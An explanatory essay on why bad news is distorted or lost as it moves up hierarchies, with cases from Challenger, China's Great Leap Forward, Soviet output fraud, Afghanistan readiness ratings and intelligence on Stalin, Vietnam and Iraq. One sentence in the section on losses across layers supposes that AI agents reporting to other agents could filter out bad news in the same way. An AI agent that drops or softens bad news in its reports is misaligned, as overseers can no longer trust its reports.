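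In an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Keil and his co-authors draw on their own studies to describe who misreports and when. In a survey of about 250 members of state government project teams, people with higher career aspirations or a greater taste for risk were more likely to misreport. People whose workplace tolerated self-interest were also more likely to misreport than those whose colleagues kept strictly to rules and professional codes. Another study found that employees were less likely to report a problem if they thought it was their own fault or that there was still time to fix it. Someone who keeps quiet about a fault he expects to repair soon may not think he is hiding anything. But if the repair fails, he has to report both the fault and the delay.

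People can find it easier to report bad news when they can blame someone else, but this varies by country. Being able to blame an outside supplier made American employees more willing to report bad news, but it did not have this effect on South Korean employees.

Keil and his co-authors warn that two common ways executives try to improve reporting, putting a senior person in charge of a project and sending in auditors, can make it worse. Project managers shaded their reports more when the executive above them had more power over their careers. They were also less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed. One interviewee said it would be "career suicide" to tell an executive vice-president to cancel such a project.

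In several state government cases, staff tried to keep auditors from finding out the true status of the project. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and increased their scrutiny, which led the staff to hide more. Trust was already low in these cases, so they are not evidence that audits usually backfire.

Doubts can also disappear after someone has reported them. A study of three failed Canadian IT projects found that staff had tried, without success, to warn people who could have changed course. Auditors told the researchers that executives played down or ignored their warnings. Consultants gave a clear warning about HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, in late March 2013, and some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Some members of Congress said they were still hearing in September that the project was on track. The site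 opened on 1 October and worked badly for weeks.

### How losses multiply across layers

In a large organisation, a warning may have to pass through several people before it reaches anyone who can act on it. Gordon Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) argued that small distortions at each level of a hierarchy can add up to a large one at the top. In 1967, the economist Oliver Williamson used a similar idea to explain what limits the size of firms. In his model, managers lose some control at every level, so each added level makes a firm harder to run.

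Suppose there are five levels, and each passes on 80 per cent of the bad news it receives. The share that reaches the top is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about a third. Nobody in this chain is especially secretive, since each person suppresses only one item in five. If all the good news gets through, the picture at the top is also badly skewed. An organisation with 100 pieces of good news and 100 of bad at the bottom sends up 100 good and 33 bad, so it looks three-quarters good. The same multiplication can apply to ministries collecting production figures or to AI agents that report to other agents.

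Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Organizational Information Systems* describes how units summarise and delay messages to keep the volume manageable, and how they change the meaning of messages because of their motives or the limits of human attention. A manager who has to condense ten one-page reports into a single page cannot keep every reservation. If she cuts the uncertain points first because the firm conclusions seem more useful, she will remove doubts without meaning to mislead anyone.

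Some of the evidence that messages degrade in this way comes from experiments in which each person hears a message and repeats it to the next. Laing (1980), in *Communication and its constraints on the structure of organisations*, ran one to find out how much information a chain of command might lose, and suggested that the loss could seriously limit an organisation's effectiveness. But Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour in a real setting and found no sign of distortion, although laboratory experiments had led researchers to expect it. This may be because people outside a laboratory can hear the same story from several others and ask questions about it.

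The 33 per cent figure also depends on each level deciding independently, with the same odds of passing a problem up. Suppose instead that the first manager drops the 20 per cent of problems too small to matter, and everyone above agrees that the rest are serious. Then 80 per cent of the bad news reaches the top. Applying the first level's loss to all five levels would badly underestimate how much gets through.

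Reitzig and Maciejovsky set out two opposing predictions about how people behave when there are more levels above them. Some economists expect middle managers to pass more information upwards in a taller hierarchy, because they can rely on their superiors to check it again. Organisational psychologists point to tendencies that would lead managers to pass on less.

A second channel helps if it is independent of the first. If two separate chains of five levels each deliver a third of the bad news, the chance that at least one delivers a given item is 1 − 0.67 × 0.67, or about 55 per cent. With three chains it is about 70 per cent. But two chains that start from the same misleading source will repeat the same mistake. In *Input Distortion and Observer Overlap in Decision-Making*, three-man teams simulated a military operation, with two observers processing information and the third man making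 decisions. Distorted information made the decisions slower and less accurate, and having the two observers cover the same ground did not reduce the harm.

Downs recommended using outside sources as well as overlapping channels. A customer's complaint or a newspaper story can reach the head of an organisation without passing through its managers. A leader who knows roughly how much her managers filter out can also allow for it. If she hears about 33 faults and believes her managers filter out two-thirds, she can estimate that there are about 100. But she won't know what the other 67 are, and they may include the most serious one.

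### The *Challenger* accident

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in unusually cold weather, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the coldest launch until then. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged their reasoning during a conference call. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation. Marshall's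 managers had not passed it on to the two levels of NASA management above them.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a much wider gap between engineers and managers. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At odds of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

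The managers' figure of about 1 in 100,000 does not seem to have started as an engineer's estimate that others then softened, although five levels of management that each divided a risk of 1 in 100 by four would produce it. Feynman reported that a safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

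He offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding. Or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they had barely communicated with their engineers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued for a version of the sincere explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). O-ring damage first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers and managers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. When later flights came back with worse damage, they expanded what they considered acceptable, and each safe return seemed to prove them right. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, they recorded these judgements openly in their flight reviews, and Thiokol's engineers had supported the judgements for years. She also argued that the Marshall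 managers followed NASA's ordinary reporting rules the night before the launch, because Thiokol had formally withdrawn its objection.

Before *Challenger*'s last flight, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one, which made it easy to become too confident. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row was 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 79 per cent. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as the managers claimed, the chance was almost 100 per cent. The safe returns therefore favoured the managers' figure only slightly. Feynman compared relying on past successes to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

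Vaughan's account is more convincing about the years of flight reviews than about the final evening. Not everyone had come to see the risk as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his company in a memo that a failed seal could cause a catastrophe and the loss of human life. During the private discussion on the eve of the launch, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The people above the engineers had heard their doubts when they sent up an approval. They may have sincerely believed the engineers were wrong, but the officials at the top had no chance to judge the doubts for themselves.

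### Lies or optimism in cost forecasts?

People have long argued over whether favourable forecasts for large construction projects are lies. Boston's "Big Dig" highway project was completed in 2007, nine years late, at a cost of more than $14.6 billion. Governing's *Public Projects and the Optimism Trap* puts the overrun at $12 billion and advises public managers not to deceive their leaders or themselves. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has argued that the deception of leaders deserves much more of the blame than it usually gets.

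In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl studied 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. They ruled out honest technical mistakes because the errors leaned too far in one direction, and excessive optimism because forecasters should have learned from experience, yet forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They concluded that the cause was strategic misrepresentation, or lying, by people who wanted their projects approved.

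The assumption that people learn to be less optimistic is weak. People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they have nobody to deceive. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 56. *Delusions of Success* (2003), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, argues that business planners are over-optimistic because they concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect the results of similar ones. A planner who thinks each tunnel is unique will not learn much from the last one, and she may have moved to another job before anyone knows what it cost.

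Testimony from forecasters gives Flyvbjerg's view more direct support. Martin Wachs, a transport researcher, reported in *When Planners Lie with Numbers* (1989) that planners, engineers and economists had told him they had repeatedly revised forecasts because their superiors disliked the results. They knew the published figure differed from their own judgement. But people who volunteer such stories may not be typical, so the testimony cannot show how many forecasts were dishonest.

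Overruns can also appear when the forecasts are unbiased. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013) pointed out that governments choose which projects to build partly based on the forecasts. Suppose ten projects would each cost 100 million, and honest forecasters put five of them at 80 million and five at 120 million. If the government builds only the five that look cheap, every project it builds will run 25 per cent over budget, even though the forecasters were right on average. Nobody sees the five overestimates because those projects are never built.

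Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) objected to how Flyvbjerg and his colleagues measured cost overruns. Flyvbjerg's team compared final costs with the budget at the time of the decision to build, but projects often grow after that. If a city adds two stations to a railway, the extra cost does not show that anyone lied about the original plan. Flyvbjerg defends the early budget as the baseline because decision-makers relied on it. That is a good reason to measure the overrun from there, but it doesn't establish why the overrun happened.

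Flyvbjerg now gives optimism a larger role than he once did. He expects it to explain more where planners face little political pressure, and deliberate misrepresentation to explain more where they face a lot. This is plausible but hard to test with cost data alone, because pressure from above can also make planners more hopeful.

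## How did false progress figures reach governments?

Governments have sometimes relied on false output figures for years, typically when they judged officials by numbers the officials supplied themselves. This happened even though a false report of last month's output would seem easier to catch than an underestimate of a tunnel's cost, since someone can check whether the tanks or the grain exist.

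### China's Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. The Communist Party merged farms into large communes, and about 41 million people left farming for other work. Mao still expected the communes to grow more food, and local officials competed to report bigger harvests to him. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the record claims of that summer. In June, officials in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tons per hectare. By September, officials in Qinghai were claiming more than four times as much. In Guangdong, the record claim for rice reached about 450 tons per hectare.

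Officials passed harvest figures up level by level to the provinces, which reported to Beijing. All 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list overstated their 1958 harvest. Jilin, the most accurate, added 13 per cent. Sichuan reported twice what it had grown, and Shandong about four times. The government claimed a national grain harvest of 375 million tons. It cut the figure to 250 million in 1959, and later official statistics put the harvest at 200 million.

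Officials could see that enthusiasm for Mao's policies was rewarded and caution was punished. Mao promoted Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter, to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, lost his post. Even Zhou Enlai, the premier, had to confess that he had been too conservative. A provincial leader who reported an ordinary harvest when a neighbouring province claimed an enormous one risked looking incompetent or disloyal.

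In Prendergast's model of yes men, the manager knows why her workers agree with her and allows for it. Mao also discounted the reports he received, but too little. At a party meeting late in 1958, some officials claimed a harvest of 450 million tons or more, and he decided to publish a figure of 375 million. That was about a sixth lower, but the true harvest was less than half of what they claimed. Fan and colleagues suggest that wishful thinking kept him from discounting the reports enough. He also had little to check them against. The state had banned private grain markets, so there were no rising prices to indicate a shortage. Newspapers printed the record yields, and local officials stage-managed visiting leaders' tours.

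The government then acted on the claims. Its leaders worried about what to do with so much grain, and in 1959 farmers planted it on about a tenth less land. The harvest fell by roughly 15 per cent that year, but procurement, the state's compulsory purchase of grain from the villages, rose by 10 per cent. The state's share of the crop therefore rose by nearly 30 per cent. Net exports reached a record 4.16 million tons, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year at a bare ration of 200 kilograms each. Early in 1959 Mao endorsed a report that peasants were hiding their grain, which gave officials an explanation for missed quotas that fitted the false figures.

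Estimates of deaths in the 1959–61 famine range from about 16 million to 45 million. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where perhaps a million people died, officials guarded the roads and intercepted letters asking for help. Investigators from Beijing uncovered the deaths there in late 1960, and the central government began nationwide relief in early 1961.

Fan and colleagues tried to infer when each level of government knew about the famine from how it handled grain. Beijing decided how much to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959 at the latest, provincial officials were selling back more grain where the famine was worse. Beijing did not start to favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. The researchers conclude that the provinces knew about the famine long before the centre did.

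But leaders in Beijing may have known more than the movement of grain suggests. They could have been aware of hunger in the countryside and still gone on taking grain to feed the cities and to export. Mao had heard doubts about the campaign from his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who criticised it in a letter to him in July 1959. Mao dismissed Peng, and after that officials had even less reason to report a bad harvest.

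In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) tried to measure the effect of leaders' ambition by comparing provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. Excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher under alternate members, which they associated with roughly one extra death per thousand people. Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao challenged the study in 2014. That year, in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung tested the idea again on leaders who ranked close to the line between the two grades and reported an especially large difference among them.

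In 2023 the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the 2011 article, issued an *Expression of Concern* saying that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable and that its original data are unavailable. The study also examined how much grain officials took, not what they reported. The case that officials made false reports for the sake of their careers therefore rests mostly on the promotions, the purges and the timing of the record claims.

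Honest reports could also have led to famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, blame a procurement system that could not adjust to the actual harvest and that took a larger share from more productive regions. Suppose one village normally grows 350 kilograms of grain per person and another grows 200. To leave everyone 200, the state sets a quota of 150 per person for the first village and none for the second. Then both harvests fall by 20 per cent, but the quotas stay the same. The first village grows 280 and keeps 130, while the second keeps all 160 it grows. If people need 140 to survive, only the more productive village starves, even though the two villages have enough between them. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in the data, with higher rural death rates where food production per person was higher, but only during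 the famine.

Rigid quotas explain where people died better than false reports do, but they do less to explain why procurement rose as the harvest fell, or why a country on the edge of famine planted less grain. Fan and colleagues attribute the decline in output to the communes and the loss of farm workers. False reports did not start the decline, and their main effect was probably to delay the response. About two million people died in 1961, compared with more than ten million in 1960, although villages kept less grain on average in 1961 than in any of the three years before. If relief explains that drop in deaths, starting it a year earlier might have saved millions of lives, but only if accurate reports would have persuaded Mao to send it.

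### Soviet managers and the plan

In the Soviet Union, the directors of factories and farms reported their output against a plan that had the force of law. Missing the monthly target by one percentage point could cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary, and repeated failure could damage his career. Managers who fell short sometimes added fictional goods to their reports, a practice so common that Russian had a word for the additions, *pripiski*.

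Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, studied false progress figures using once-secret Soviet archives. He drew on summaries of 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946–47 and 88 cases that party investigators considered proven between 1943 and 1962. Where the records give the size of the fraud, it averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party's cases. Small frauds seldom reached investigators in Moscow, so these were probably much larger than usual. Former Soviet officials told interviewers that small additions to the figures were everywhere, while large ones were rare and dangerous.

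In one case, a small lie about timing grew. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in the Urals reported to Moscow that it had completed its August plan, which it actually finished on 15 September. Because of the delay, 44 per cent of the September plan was still outstanding on the last day of that month. The provincial party secretary found out and, instead of telling Moscow, gave the director until 5 October to catch up. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of the September plan, which it did not finish until 15 October. The minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned the prize, and their grumbling probably exposed the fraud.

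The party secretary covered for the factory because Moscow judged him by its results too. Officials who supervised farms and factories needed fulfilled plans on record to win promotion or avoid criticism, so an honest report from below could hurt them as much as it hurt the manager. Customers also had reasons to cooperate. In the Ovruch district of Ukraine in 1960, a state office paid farms for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms promised to deliver in spring. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms paid the office the retail price for them, about twice what they had received. The records showed that the farms had sold 2,000 tons and the office had resold them at the planned margin, when in fact the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine had gone without the potatoes.

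Even the party's own investigators were lenient. In four out of five proven cases, the worst penalty was reassignment to another post, and the investigators considered prosecution in only about one case in seven. Harrison suggests several reasons. Experienced managers were scarce. Everybody had to break some rules to get anything done, so superiors could not easily tell a loyal manager from a self-serving one. And if the plan was impossible, punishing the manager would have drawn attention to the mistake of whoever set it. But during the crackdown of 1946–47, courts sent most offenders to prison and sentenced four people to death.

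The most notorious fraud followed a promise by Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, to triple the province's meat deliveries in a single year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, and he endorsed the promise in public. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as already made, and they counted meat that provinces had bought from one another more than once. The meat never reached Soviet consumers, and Larionov shot himself. The scandal became public in January 1961.

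Harrison argues that the lies in Riazan may have prevented something worse. If Larionov had cheated less, he would have had to slaughter even more of the herd, leaving less meat for later years. In China, false reports made things worse because the state used them to decide how much real grain to take. So the harm depends partly on whether a superior accepts a false figure in place of real goods or demands more goods because of it.

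Managers who lied rarely claimed more than they needed to. In the 16 cases where Harrison could find the claimed figure, the median was 100.9 per cent of the plan. A larger claim would have risked a higher target the next year.

Western economists had to judge how much this padding distorted Soviet statistics. In 1956 Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating". He argued that managers probably exaggerated by about the same proportion each year, so growth rates would still be roughly right. Suppose real output rises from 100 to 110 and managers add 5 per cent in both years. They report 105 and then 115.5, and growth is still 10 per cent. But if they add 10 per cent in the second year, they report 121, and growth appears to be 15 per cent. Harrison found that the amount of cheating varied. Cases came in three waves, the largest in 1960, and the average fraud was bigger when there were more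 cases. This suggests that cheating itself had increased, because a stricter search for offenders would have turned up many small cases. He concludes that padding probably did little to distort long-run Soviet growth figures, though it may have distorted those for particular years.

### The United States in Afghanistan

Soviet managers could blame an impossible plan, and American army officers have had a similar complaint. A 2002 study at the US Army War College found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Even a commander who did nothing else could have completed only 86 per cent of the training, but his superiors expected him to report 100 per cent.

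For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, two retired army officers who taught at the War College, asked scores of officers how they dealt with the army's training and reporting requirements. The officers usually denied at first that they had ever made a false report, but after about 20 minutes they started to describe some. In one unit, the smartest member of each nine-man squad took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another unit gave its mandatory training on sexual assault by calling the platoons to the radio and telling them not to touch girls.

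Several of the Pentagon staff who received these reports told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the data, and one said that he used to send in false data himself. The researchers call this "mutually agreed deception". It resembles the economists' equilibrium, in which the principal discounts what she hears, but the officers guessed differently about which requirements mattered, so a general could know that some reports were false without knowing which. For example, some officers thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had fired his weapon by accident, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline.

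Officers had reasons other than bonuses to lie. A commander who truthfully reported 85 per cent would stand out among colleagues who all reported 100, at a time when the army was cutting jobs. Others said they lied to protect their soldiers' leave or get them hot showers. Wong and Gerras did not survey a representative sample, so their work shows how officers came to make false reports but not how many did.

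The same habits affected reports from war zones. American commanders had to rate the readiness of the local forces they were training, from red (weakest) to green (strongest). One colonel described marking a unit down to red when he arrived and up to green before he left. The low first rating was as useful to him as the high last one, because the improvement looked like his achievement. If every commander did this, each would report progress over his one-year tour, and the next would start again from red.

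Auditors found problems with the ratings of Afghan forces well before the war ended. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an office Congress created in 2008 to oversee spending there, reported in 2010 that the rating system had overstated the forces' abilities and that some units with the top rating could not operate independently. In 2017 it found that later assessments had concentrated on easily counted things such as staff, equipment and training, and had obscured corruption and the will to fight. Nobody can say exactly how far the assessments overstated the forces' strength. In 2016 the inspector general warned that neither the United States nor the Afghan government really knew how many Afghan soldiers and police were available for duty.

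In December 2019 the *Washington Post* published notes from the inspector general's interviews with more than 400 people involved in the war in Afghanistan. The newspaper had gone to court to get them. Bob Crowley, an army colonel who had been an adviser in Kabul, said that people altered every data point to present the best possible picture. The following month John Sopko, the inspector general, told Congress that the system had created an incentive that almost required people to lie.

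The Defense Department replied that it had never intended to mislead Congress or the public, and that most of the people interviewed were speaking with hindsight. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected the idea of a coordinated lie and said that officials had given honest assessments based on what they knew at the time. He may have been right that nobody coordinated it, since commanders who each wanted to show progress during their own tour could have produced a misleading picture independently. The point about hindsight is fair for some of the interviews, but it does not apply to the 2010 audit, which came out during the war.

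False progress reports probably explain only part of the failure in Afghanistan. The inspector general published reports every quarter, so Congress and successive presidents had warnings they could have acted on. After Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021, the same office concluded that the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors was the most important single cause. Inflated ratings may better explain why the speed of the collapse surprised people in Washington.

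### Checking growth figures from space

Governments also publish figures about their own performance, and statisticians can come under pressure to make those figures look good. The Becker Friedman Institute cites an extreme case in which the Soviet state executed the organisers of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. It also mentions reports that Li Keqiang, later China's premier, admitted that official output figures were unreliable. By a widely reported account, he said he preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

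Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used a measure that is even harder for governments to manipulate, the brightness of a country's lights at night as seen from satellites. Lights tend to spread and brighten as an economy grows. Suppose a 10 per cent increase in light in democracies usually goes with 3 per cent growth in reported GDP (the total value of what an economy produces). If an autocracy's lights also grow by 10 per cent but it reports 4 per cent growth, the extra percentage point may be exaggeration. Martinez found such a gap across many countries and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent.

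The overstatement is 35 per cent of the growth rate, so true growth of 3 per cent would become about 4 per cent in the official figures. If a government repeated this error every year for 20 years, the economy would look about 22 per cent larger than it was.

Autocracies still produced less light for the same reported growth after Martinez accounted for many national characteristics, including the structure of the economy and access to electricity. Without those adjustments, the gap might simply reflect different industries or an electricity network that reaches fewer people. Comparing changes in light rather than levels also removes some of these differences, as economists explain on VoxEU, because a country that always uses little light is compared only with itself.

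The timing of the exaggeration is better evidence that governments were cheating. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), found that the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that the excess growth was concentrated in public investment and government spending, which outsiders cannot easily check. Autocracies did not seem to inflate their figures for international trade, which the other country also records.

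A difference that changes over time could still distort the comparison, for instance if autocracies tend to invest in projects that add to GDP but give off little light. Older satellites also could not detect much further brightening in city centres that were already very bright. The 35 per cent is an average, so it cannot show that any particular government lied about its growth in a particular year.

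## Do intelligence services tell leaders what they want to hear?

The officials who inflated harvests and factory output were reporting on their own results. Intelligence analysts mostly report on other countries, so bad news doesn't usually mean they have done their jobs badly, and they should find it easier to be candid than a factory director does. But they work for leaders who often already have a policy, and who can promote them or ignore their reports.

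The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicisation as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. His 2011 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark*, distinguishes a direct form, in which someone bullies analysts into changing their findings, from an indirect one, in which analysts pick up signals about the desired answer and see who gets rewarded for giving it. Intelligence managers can put both kinds of pressure on their own staff. In the SMU interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, he complained that people constantly use the word "politicisation" without defining it, sometimes for any overlap between intelligence and policy.

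Rovner expects intelligence agencies to face the most pressure when leaders have publicly committed to a controversial policy. The agencies' support is unusually persuasive because they have secrets that nobody else can see. Rovner (2015), in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, also warned of "soft politicization", in which officials tone down their assessments without being pressured, to keep their access to policymakers. Such an official may think he is saving his influence for a more important occasion, like the engineer in Morris's model who hides a minor fault.

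Robert Jervis, who studied intelligence failures for decades, argued that presidents want clear answers partly because they have to win support for their policies and partly because they need peace of mind, according to *The Limits of Intelligence*, a summary of his argument in The Wilson Quarterly. Even good news can be unwelcome. The CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not necessarily fall to communism if South Vietnam did, which was reassuring about Asia but undermined a main argument for the war.

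Reports can also become distorted on their way to the leader. The head of an agency chooses which reports to forward, and can send five that support the leader's view and leave out a sixth that contradicts it. Summaries can also remove doubt, as they do inside companies. Suppose an analyst writes that one untested informant claims an army has moved two divisions, and that no photographs confirm it. Her section head shortens this to "reporting indicates that two divisions have moved", and the morning briefing carries the headline "Army moves two divisions".

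A leader may also receive an accurate assessment and misdescribe it in public. Engelsberg Ideas' *An attack on US intelligence* accuses an American president of claiming more about Iran in public than the intelligence supported. Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, says everyone agrees in principle that analysts should keep political opinions out of their assessments. This makes politicisation a useful accusation for all sides, so it helps to check in each case what the analysts believed and what the leader was told.

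### Stalin and the German invasion

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and caught Joseph Stalin by surprise, although his spies had been warning him for months. In a review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, the CIA historian Donald Steury (2006) cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941.

Murphy followed the careers of three intelligence chiefs. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's belief that Hitler would not attack until he had dealt with Britain. Golikov prospered. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the secret police, passed on warnings until the day Germany attacked. He kept his job during the war and fell into disgrace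 afterwards. Proskurov was also an air force officer, and the regime shot many of them in 1941, so his candour may not have been the only reason for his death. Even so, Stalin's other subordinates did not need to be sure why he was shot to become more careful.

According to HistoryNet, Golikov wrote off warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation. His private opinion is hard to establish, but Fitin recorded his own. In Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), Fitin recalls that his service received a report from Berlin on 16 June that Hitler had made a final decision to attack on the 22nd. Fitin believed it because he knew the man who had supplied it. His service immediately passed the report to the top, and Stalin summoned Fitin the next day and dismissed the source as a disinformer.

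Golikov's flattery therefore cannot explain the whole disaster, because accurate intelligence reached Stalin by another route. Steury concludes that Stalin's intelligence departments served him well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them.

That may be a little generous to the departments. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, Kirill Anderson points out that the warnings gave different dates and that Soviet agencies sometimes contradicted each other. The Germans were also running a deception campaign. Murphy reprints two letters, whose authenticity some historians may question, in which Hitler assured Stalin that German troops were moving east to escape British bombing. Stalin also had reason to distrust Churchill's warnings, because Churchill badly needed the Soviet Union in the war. Stalin had to choose between conflicting accounts, and Golikov gave his professional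 endorsement to the wrong one. That endorsement was very weak evidence, because an officer in Golikov's position had every reason to agree with Stalin whatever the reports contained.

### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

The American war in Vietnam had no moving front line to show who was winning. The army aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and it measured progress by body counts, the number of enemy dead that units reported after each fight. Officers had much the same reason to inflate these counts as Soviet managers had to overstate their output.

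A body count also means little unless someone knows how many enemies there are. An enemy that loses 90,000 people a year and recruits 60,000 will run out of people in 10 years if it starts with 300,000, but in almost 17 years if it starts with 500,000.

MACV, the American military command in Vietnam, was running the war and also produced the official count of enemy forces, which was used to help judge how the war was going. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, came to believe that the count was much too low. In his oral history for the LBJ Presidential Library (1984), Adams said the argument was about whom to count as an enemy in South Vietnam. The hardest group to classify was the part-time village militia, who might lay mines and traps but rarely fought as soldiers.

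Adams met resistance inside the CIA first. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*, one of his reports vanished at headquarters and turned up in a safe with the label "Indefinite Hold". The agency circulated another to a small group with nobody from MACV or the National Security Council. But a CIA account of the affair lists the opportunities Adams had to make his case, including full briefings for the board that drafted national estimates. According to that account, his colleagues and superiors thought challenging MACV decisively would take much more research. Both accounts may be right, since most of the listed opportunities came in 1967, after the episode with the safe.

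The two sides met three times that year. Jake Blood writes in *Intelligence Drama* that they seemed close to agreement early on, but that the dispute broke out after MACV's intelligence branch changed leaders. In September George Carver, who advised the CIA's director on Vietnam, went to Saigon to settle the numbers. On 10 September he cabled home his conclusion that General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander, had given an instruction "tantamount to direct order" that the total must not exceed 300,000, apparently because a higher figure would bring too much criticism from the press. Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, quotes the cable in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*.

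Within days the CIA compromised. A draft estimate that summer had put the total, including militia, at more than 400,000. The final version in November described the militia but left them out of the count, and put military strength at less than 250,000. Johnson and his advisers received a CIA figure that many of the agency's own analysts thought misleading.

MACV had a reasonable argument for leaving the militia out of its count, since many of them were badly armed and could not mount an attack. But that argument does not explain a limit on the total. If Carver was right, MACV's officers had to keep the total below 300,000 whatever the evidence showed, so they would have had to cut something else if they discovered a new regiment.

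This dispute is unusually well documented because Westmoreland later sued the broadcaster CBS over a documentary that accused him of manipulating the figures. He dropped the case before the jury reached a verdict, but the historian Edwin Moïse notes that the trial, in 1984 and 1985, made a huge amount of information public.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, on Iraq. It concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably had as much as 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the United States invaded in March 2003, investigators found no such stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

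President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out why US intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. The commission's *Case Study* of Iraq found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement. Every analyst the commission questioned denied that it had, and said they had believed what they wrote.

The commission blamed an assumption that Iraq had weapons, which had grown stronger over the years. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American analysts had thought Iraq would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war, they discovered that it had been much closer to having one. Because they had underestimated Saddam Hussein once, they gradually began to require proof that he did not have weapons.

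When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies decided they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story. If they took even a denial as proof that Iraq was hiding a weapons programme, nothing Iraq told them could change their minds.

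Some analysts also sensed that disagreement was unwelcome. Those at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons analysis centre, described managers who rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. An Energy Department analyst said the department did not want to announce just before a war that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

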